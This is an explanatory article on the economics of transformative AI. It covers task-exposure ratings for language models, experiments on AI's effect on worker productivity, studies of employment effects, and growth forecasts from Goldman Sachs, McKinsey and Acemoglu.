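# The Economics of Transformative AI in 2023: Exposure Studies, Productivity Experiments and Growth Forecasts

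## Tasks and exposure: how much work language models could speed up

The economics of transformative AI is the study of how very capable artificial intelligence would affect work, output and growth. "Transformative" means changing the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The subject drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can write, summarise, answer questions and produce code. LLMs are one kind of generative AI, which also includes systems that make images and sound.

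The first widely cited estimates came out within a year. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on the speed of AI progress in January 2023. In March, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang released an experiment on professional writing, and Goldman Sachs forecast AI's effect on jobs and output. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), released the same month, estimated how much American work LLMs could speed up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed in April with a study of customer-support agents. The consultancy McKinsey estimated the value of generative AI in June, and in September a group of researchers published an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

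Labour economists have long treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a technology can do or help with, and much of this work uses the same approach. An LLM may help a teacher mark homework, for example, but not keep order in a classroom. The usual source for the tasks is O\*NET, a US government database that lists what people do in about a thousand occupations.

Estimating how much working time AI could save across the economy requires three numbers: the share of work it can speed up, the fraction of time it saves on that work, and the share of workers who use it. In a hypothetical example, if AI can speed up half of all working time, saves 30% of the time on that half, and 40% of workers use it, it frees 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6% of all hours. If output stays the same, labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises by a little over 6%. Davidson's draft applies similar reasoning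 to AI research, where faster work leads to better AI.

### How the 2023 ratings work

Eloundou and colleagues estimated the first of the three numbers. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells the models. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, along with 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general actions that can recur across occupations, such as "Study scripts to determine project requirements". The authors, along with contractors who already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, rated every activity and some of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated all the tasks under slightly different instructions.

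Each rater imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop and access to the LLM, and chose a label:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot halve the time the task takes at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of face-to-face contact also go here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, cuts the time by at least half at equal quality. Translating a text is an example.
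- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone falls short, but software that someone could build on top of it would halve the time. Searching a company's own documents is an example. The authors also put tasks that need image tools here.

"Equal quality" means that the recipient would not notice or care that an LLM had helped with the work. Repairing faulty factory equipment is E0. Prescribing antihistamines is E2, because the model can suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, but a doctor still has to decide. Exposure is a judgement about time, and it does not show whether a worker who finishes early takes on more work or loses their job.

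From the labels the authors computed three scores for each occupation:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Take an invented job with ten tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its α is 0.2, its β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its ζ is 0.6. The half weight in β stands for the extra investment that added software requires. (In many of their calculations the authors also gave O\*NET's "core" tasks twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, which the example leaves out.)

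### What they found

About 15% of all tasks were rated as directly exposed. With added software, the share rose to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. The most widely cited figures were that 80% of workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

Both of those figures use β, which counts each E1 task fully and each E2 task as half. A job in which every task is E2 therefore scores 0.5, the same as a job in which half the tasks are E1 and the rest are not exposed. The 19% figure changes a great deal depending on which score is used.

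| Score | Average over all tasks (human / GPT-4 ratings) | Workers in jobs that score at least half | Correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 15% / 14% | 3% | 0.22 |
| β | 31% / 35% | 19% | 0.59 |
| ζ | 47% / 56% | 49% | 0.65 |

The later journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports a similar spread: 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks exposed to LLMs with simple interfaces, and just over 46% do when likely software is included. The 19% figure is a compromise between the two that depends on an assumed weight of 0.5.

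Better-paid jobs tended to score higher. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much preparation they need. No workers in the lowest zone held jobs with a β above one half, compared with 34.5% in the fourth zone, which typically requires a bachelor's degree, and 26% in the fifth. Jobs that rely on writing and programming scored higher than those that rely on science and critical thinking. Interpreters, survey researchers and public relations specialists were near the top of the human ratings. For 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 labelled any task as exposed.

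The title "GPTs are GPTs" plays on two meanings of the abbreviation: OpenAI's generative pre-trained transformers, and general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, as the steam engine did. Eloundou and colleagues argued that LLMs are general-purpose technologies. Their evidence for wide spread is the range of occupations with some exposure, and their evidence for further inventions is the gap between α and ζ. The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because raters could choose E2 whenever it was "easy to imagine" suitable software. The gap therefore measures what raters could picture in early 2023, before most of that software existed.

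### Weak points in the ratings

"GPTs are GPTs" acknowledges several problems with its ratings. The human raters mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails a confirmation, and no single label can be right for both. The raters knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they were often guessing about other people's work. The paper also calls its 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and predicts that real time savings will be lower than estimated.

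People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed (E1), but the correlation between their labels, 0.22 in the table, is a better measure of agreement. Each gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who assigned it at random at that rate would still agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Agreement was much better on ζ and on the ranking of whole occupations, so the scores are more reliable for comparing occupations than for judging any one task.

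Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast how fast firms would adopt LLMs or how many jobs would be lost. Their ratings were also based on the models of the time, and the instructions described a system that could take in 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year. Models have improved a lot since then. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task leading models can complete in half of attempts has doubled about every three months since 2024.

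Newer models given the same instructions often produce different exposure scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three recent models rate identical tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a factor of 3.6, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57%. Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rates them as far less exposed, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Changing the rater also moved one county-level estimate of AI's effect on employment from a significant fall to an insignificant rise.

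Two other papers suggest that the method can be repaired. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) gives the rating models current evidence to work from and reports scores that are often lower than those of 2023, though not for market research analysts. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a new rubric based on whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Under this rubric, occupation scores from different models correlated at about 0.97, which suggests that the 2023 wording was part of the problem. However, correlation ignores differences in level, so models can agree on the order of occupations while disagreeing on how exposed they are.

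### Do people use AI where the ratings said they could?

Anthropic has checked the 2023 ratings against use of its Claude models. Its Economic Index matches anonymised conversations to O\*NET tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, 97% of the observed use fell on tasks with a β of 0.5 or 1, and only 3% on tasks that the 2023 raters had judged out of reach. Those out-of-reach tasks make up about half the database, so the ratings predicted use well, although it was easy to predict that people wouldn't use a chatbot for physical tasks such as bricklaying.

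A high exposure score is a poor guide to how much AI an occupation uses today. Anthropic counted a task as covered if it found enough work-related use of Claude for it, giving full weight to automation and half weight to use that assists a person. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated as exposed in 2023, but Claude covered 33%. Raters also marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. The true gap is smaller than these figures suggest because the count excludes use of other companies' models.

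Anthropic also compared its coverage measure with the US government's job projections for 2024 to 2034. The relationship was slight, with projected growth 0.6 points lower for each additional ten percentage points of coverage. The 2023 scores alone were not correlated with projected growth.

Usage data have their own bias, because Claude's users don't represent the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical occupations hold 3.4% of US jobs but generate 32% of consumer Claude conversations. When they reweighted the data to match the workforce, the link with the job projections shrank by 45%. They then ran the same employment regression on US survey data for 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the conversations. Switching from Claude's consumer product to its enterprise channel reversed the sign of the result. Reweighting shrank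 the estimated effect by 93% for Anthropic's measure, making it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, where it remained significant.

### Have exposed occupations lost jobs?

In the best-known test, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorted occupations into fifths by the β scores GPT-4 gave them in 2023 and tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month in the records of ADP, a payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

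Firms hired fewer young people but did not increase dismissals. The losses were also largest where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, as one would expect if AI were responsible. This last test relies on Claude conversations, so Yin and Ogut's objection applies to it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, and their own checks give reason for caution. The most exposed fifth lost about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It is hard to know which figure to prefer, because education could reflect a separate cause, such as pandemic damage to schooling, or could be what makes a job easy for an LLM. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only about 2, and possibly zero, in a national survey.

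Timing is the other difficulty. Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The change tracked the rise in US interest rates. Once they accounted for how exposed occupations respond to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for interest rates, but their estimate barely changed.

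The two results conflict less than they seem to. Insurance claims mostly miss people looking for a first job, the group at issue in the payroll data. The interest-rate controls also differ. One tests whether exposed occupations did worse when rates were high, but it could absorb some of AI's effect because rates began rising in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT's release. The other uses each occupation's sensitivity to rate changes before 2020. It mostly picks up industries that make goods and may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. In the payroll data, the gap kept widening to mid-2026, after rates had come down, which would not be expected if interest rates were the only cause.

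A more direct approach is to ask which firms and workers actually use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) found that permanent hires of young people had also fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms that used AI heavily had much the same total employment as other firms.

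This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that AI caused the fall in young people's jobs, but the Danish records end in December 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also cannot detect a change that affects both, such as firms everywhere hiring fewer junior workers because they expect AI to do the work soon. Exposure scores cannot establish the cause either, because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs for graduates and differ from other occupations in many ways besides AI.

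Unemployment data so far show little sign of harm from AI. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, though the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in those occupations had fallen by about 14%, a barely statistically significant drop. Hiring can fall without raising unemployment, because young people who are not hired may stay in education or take other jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first with enough AI in workplaces to show an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers. Including those who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase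 in 2026.

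## Experiments: how much AI changed the speed and quality of work

The exposure ratings were guesses about how much faster work would become with an LLM. Three studies released in 2023 measured the change in professional writing, customer support and management consulting. All three found large gains and found that weaker performers gained most on work that suited the AI. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu later used results like these to forecast AI's effect on the whole economy.

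### Professional writing

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023. Participants included marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each completed two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. They earned $10, plus up to $14 based on the quality of their work.

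After the first task, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups made a similar effort. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ in skill or motivation only by chance, so a large gap in their results can be attributed to ChatGPT. Three professionals from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

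The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time, finishing 11 minutes faster than the other group's average of 27, and its grades were 18% higher. The effect on people who used the tool was larger, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10 to 20% of the other group did. The share of people using it therefore differed by 60 to 70 percentage points between the groups. Dividing 11 minutes by that difference suggests that users saved roughly 16 to 18 minutes, which would pass the 50% test in the exposure ratings.

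The gap between strong and weak writers narrowed when they used ChatGPT. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on the second and finished about ten minutes faster, while people with high grades saved the same time and kept their high grades. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so the first grade was a much weaker predictor of the second.

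This happened mostly because ChatGPT's writing replaced the participants' own. A third of the ChatGPT group reported handing in ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but most of them were active for no more than two minutes after pasting in the text. Their grades were no higher than those similar evaluators gave to raw ChatGPT output. The experiment therefore shows that weak writers can hand in better texts with ChatGPT, but it gives no evidence that their own writing skills improved.

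Noy and Zhang chose tasks that suited ChatGPT well. The instructions were short and complete, and the texts required no knowledge of a particular company or customer. Nobody checked the texts for factual accuracy, because Noy and Zhang could not afford to have evaluators do it. Someone has to do that checking at work, and they expected the gains in real jobs to be somewhat smaller. Two months after the experiment, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used the tool in their job in the past week, compared with 27% of the other participants.

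### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied ordinary work over many months. Their data cover 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software firm. The firm gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. It suggested replies during the chat and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

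Most of the rollout was not random. The firm introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter, but only two people could run the training sessions and the budget capped the number of users. Members of the same team therefore got access at different times, which made a comparison possible. Suppose that an agent resolves 2.0 issues an hour before getting the assistant and 2.5 afterwards, while colleagues still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. Something other than the assistant, perhaps an easier season, presumably explains the 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 is the estimated effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The authors' equation applies it to all agents and months at once:

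yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of issues agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term αᵢ accounts for that agent's usual productivity, δₜ accounts for anything that affects all agents in that month, and Xᵢₜ is the agent's time in the job. AIᵢₜ equals 1 once the agent has access and 0 before, so β is the effect of access. The term εᵢₜ is unexplained variation.

Agents with the AI assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, but the first group had already averaged 2.0 before access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a 24% gain when they controlled only for month and location, and a 15% gain when they also compared agents with their own earlier performance and allowed for experience. The 2023 draft, which covered 5,179 agents, put the gain at 14%.

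The method assumes that agents with early and late access would have followed the same trend without the assistant. Managers chose who went first, so the estimate would be too high if they had picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, the researchers used the date when an agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date, and the estimate rose. A pilot that randomised about 50 workers gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of which workers were in its control group, so they compared the treated workers with everyone else.

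Agents in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36% more issues per hour (the draft reported 34% for novice and low-skilled workers). New agents also improved faster. After two months with the assistant, they did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in issues resolved per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. One explanation in the paper is that the assistant's suggestions distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

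The proposed explanation for the novices' gains is that the assistant passes on the practices of skilled agents. Its developer trained it on the firm's past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. After the rollout, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. That alone is weak evidence of learning, since it would also happen if agents pasted in the assistant's suggestions.

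Outages offer a better test of whether agents learned from the assistant or just relied on it. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats faster than before they first got it. The gain was small after one month of access and larger after three. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. This pattern fits learning better than reliance. However, outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. The data for these chats also show only their length, not whether the agent solved the problem.

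The study covers one firm, one occupation and a product that changed little. It has no data on wages or on the firm's overall demand for labour. The authors calculate that the firm could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours, but better support might lead more customers to ask for help.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The BCG experiment was the only one of the three that deliberately included work the AI would get wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment, appeared in its final version in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The participants were 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. BCG helped design the tasks and collected the data, and three of the nine authors worked there.

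After the consultants completed a first task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to use it well. About half of the consultants then worked through 18 tasks for a fictional shoe company, such as proposing products for neglected markets, dividing customers into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to such tasks from simple prompts.

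The other half got a business case and had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant pasted in all the material.

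| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

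On the shoe tasks, the two AI groups together completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and scored 32% higher on quality. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained more, though the better half also gained substantially. The size of the quality gain depends on what graders look for. Design students put the AI groups only 12 to 14% ahead when rating single shoe ideas for creativity alone, but their grades for the answers to all 18 tasks showed a larger gain than the original grading.

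On the brand case, AI lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 19 percentage points. It also made recommendations more persuasive, even when they were wrong. The people who graded persuasiveness did not know the right answer, like a client reading a consultant's report. A manager therefore could not rely on spotting wrong answers by their weak reasoning.

The consultants who received training did worst. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the errors to over-reliance on AI. Consistent with that, the trained group spent 12 minutes less on the case than the group without AI. Training may have made people more willing to trust the model without teaching them when it fails. But the ten-point gap between the two AI groups is uncertain, because a gap that large would appear by chance nearly one time in ten if training made no difference.

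"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" uses the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven pattern of AI's abilities. AI helps people do better on tasks inside the frontier and makes them do worse on tasks outside it. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on different sides, so a consultant can't tell from a task's difficulty whether GPT-4 will help.

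The experiment used only one case outside the frontier, and the researchers tested and revised it until it suited their purpose. The 19-point fall shows what can happen when a model misleads skilled people, but not how often this happens in ordinary consulting.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier, but they don't report testing the brand case on later models. Today's models still have uneven abilities. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

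### Have the large gains held?

The most prominent contrary result came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers list tasks from their own software projects, then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists predicted a cut of 39%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

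The interval around that estimate runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight. The developers in the trial also knew their projects well already, so, like the best customer-support agents, they had less to gain from a tool that supplies such knowledge. They badly misjudged the tool's effect, which may be the trial's most useful finding because many later claims about AI's benefits rely on what users report.

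A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, compared with 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

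The missing tasks are those where developers expect AI to help most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made the problem worse. Time has become harder to measure too, since developers often do something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out longer tasks with little supervision) works. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial can't show by how much.

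One way around the problem is to compare two AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to make an AI training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on that task, but the design doesn't measure how much the older model helped compared with no AI.

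The evidence that weaker workers gain most is more mixed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment on law exams in which AI greatly improved weak students' performance but worsened that of strong students. They also cite the opposite result from Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners AI-generated advice. The advice made no difference on average, but owners already doing well benefited, while struggling owners tended to do worse.

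The type of work may explain the difference. A support agent or an exam candidate can often use the AI's answer unchanged, so the weakest workers have the most to gain. A business owner has to choose advice that suits the business and carry it out, which takes judgement that a struggling owner may lack. If so, AI narrows gaps in performance where its output can replace a person's own work, and may widen them where using it well takes skill.

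### From faster tasks to more output

Time saved on a task does not convert directly into output per worker. Someone who needs 40% less time per text, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, could write 67% more texts per hour (1/0.6 = 1.67), but only if writing such texts were the whole job. The customer-support study measured output per worker more directly, as issues resolved per hour, and found a 15% gain. Part of the difference reflects that study's older model and different occupation.

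In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even these figures may be too high, because METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

A firm's output can rise by even less, because AI may speed up only some of the stages in making a product. For example, if writing code takes half the time needed to deliver a feature and reviewing it takes the other half, doubling the speed of writing cuts total time by a quarter, so output can rise by a third. If the AI's code also takes 20% longer to review, output can rise by only about 18%.

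Something similar seems to have happened in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and used each firm's AI adoption date much as the customer-support study used access dates. After firms adopted AI agents, engineers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. They also found no significant change in employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total workforce.

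MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that found the same pattern with larger effects. Developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match, so counting finished products may overstate what customers gained. The researchers expect AI to take over some of the slower stages as it improves, which would allow more of the gain in coding to reach the finished product.

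## From tasks to the whole economy: Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and their critics

Forecasting AI's effect on a whole economy requires assumptions about how soon firms will adopt it and how much of the time it saves will turn into extra output. In 2023 McKinsey and the bank Goldman Sachs both estimated an eventual gain of trillions of dollars a year. A year later Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, combined some of the experiments and exposure ratings from 2023 and estimated a gain of less than 1% over a decade. Nobody yet had data on how generative AI had affected national output, so the difference between these estimates comes almost entirely from assumptions.

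### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points a year

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* for Goldman's clients on 26 March 2023. Like Eloundou and colleagues, they started from O\*NET, but they used its 39 broad work activities instead of its thousands of tasks. They judged that generative AI could automate 13 of the 39, including processing information, scheduling and administration. O\*NET grades the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage up to level 4. On that assumption, AI could complete tax forms for a small business, which is level 4 in administration, but could not serve as benefits director for a large computer sales firm, which is level 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work.

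On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of US work, including 46% in office support, 44% in law and 6% in construction. The worldwide share was 18%, which Goldman's economists described as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. This figure adds up parts of jobs. If AI could do a fifth of the work of each of ten people, that counts as two full-time jobs exposed, even if all ten stay employed. The 300 million figure became the report's best-known claim and was often misread as a forecast of jobs lost.

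To estimate the effect on jobs, the economists sorted occupations by how much of their work AI could do. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs with at least half their work exposed (7% of US employment), assist those with 10 to 49% exposed (63%) and have no effect on the remaining 30%. They chose these cut-offs "for illustration".

The growth forecast then adds three effects. Firms save the labour of the replaced workers, the assisted workers produce more, and most of the replaced workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Together, they would raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, double its recent average of 1.5%. The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers reached that point roughly 20 years after they were invented.

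| Goldman's scenario | Added US productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| AI manages only level 2 tasks | 0.3 |
| Gains take 30 years instead of 10 | 0.5 |
| Gains take 20 years | 0.7 |
| No workers replaced | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Baseline | 1.5 |
| Many more workers replaced | 2.4 |
| AI manages level 6 tasks | 2.9 |

Most of the baseline estimate comes from productivity gains among people who keep their jobs, since it falls only to 1.2 or 1.3 points if AI replaces nobody. The evidence for those gains is five studies of firms that had adopted AI. Most of the studies found that output per worker grew 2 to 3 points a year faster. Over ten years, that would make a worker 22 to 34% more productive, which is in line with the experiments on generative AI. But these firms had adopted older kinds of AI, and early adopters may be well-run firms that would have grown faster anyway.

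Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could add 1.4 percentage points a year to world productivity growth over ten years, which compounds to about 15% (1.014¹⁰ = 1.149). But their headline forecast was a 7% rise in world GDP, or almost $7 trillion a year, and they did not explain the difference. In a later article, Goldman Sachs put the possible long-run gain at up to 15% of world GDP and gave two reasons to expect less. Its ordinary forecasts already include some technological progress, so adding AI on top would count part of it twice, and underlying productivity growth has been slowing. These reasons could account for the 7% figure, though Goldman Sachs did not connect them to it.

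### McKinsey's two counts

McKinsey used two methods in *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, released in June 2023. In the first, it estimated that 63 business uses would be worth a total of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year if companies adopted them fully. Gordon and Murray (2023) reported in *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* that three-quarters of this value was in customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. In software, McKinsey expected AI to replace 20 to 45% of current spending.

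The second method was to estimate how much time generative AI could save on each activity in people's jobs. It included smaller savings outside the 63 uses and raised the total to between $6.1 trillion and $7.9 trillion. Neither total is a forecast of GDP. Gains to individual firms can add up to more than the economy gains, since a company that wins customers with better marketing may take them from a competitor.

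McKinsey's estimate was much lower than Goldman's, at 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year up to 2040. Much of the difference arises because Goldman counted only the ten years of the boom, while McKinsey averaged over a longer period that included slow adoption. Spread over 30 years, Goldman's gain would be 0.5 points a year, which is within McKinsey's range.

McKinsey also estimated that generative AI and other technologies would automate half of today's work activities by about 2045, roughly a decade sooner than it had previously thought. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), the firm had already forecast in 2018 that AI would add about 1.2% a year to productivity growth up to 2030, and the 2023 report considered what generative AI would add to that.

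Outsiders can't check much of this, because McKinsey relied partly on proprietary data. Both firms also had a commercial interest in the subject, since McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and Goldman serves investors and companies that raise money for it. That is a reason to give more weight to calculations that other people can repeat, though it does not make the estimates wrong.

### Acemoglu's calculation

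The best-known sceptical estimate is easy to repeat. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in draft in April 2024, forecast total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital together. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

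If a set of tasks accounts for 5% of GDP and AI makes those tasks 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources. The theorem is accurate for small changes, but large ones shift prices and spending patterns, so multiplying the two percentages becomes less reliable.

Acemoglu based the affected share on the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which put 19.9% of GDP in exposed tasks. He then assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of these, a figure from a computer vision study in which Svanberg and colleagues compared the cost of AI systems with the wages they would save. The affected share is therefore 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP.

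For the cost saving, he averaged 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and 14% from the draft of the customer-support study, which gives 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two parts gives the answer:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07 points a year. The total in the first draft was 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for an AI to learn from. After allowing for these tasks, he estimated a total below 0.53%.

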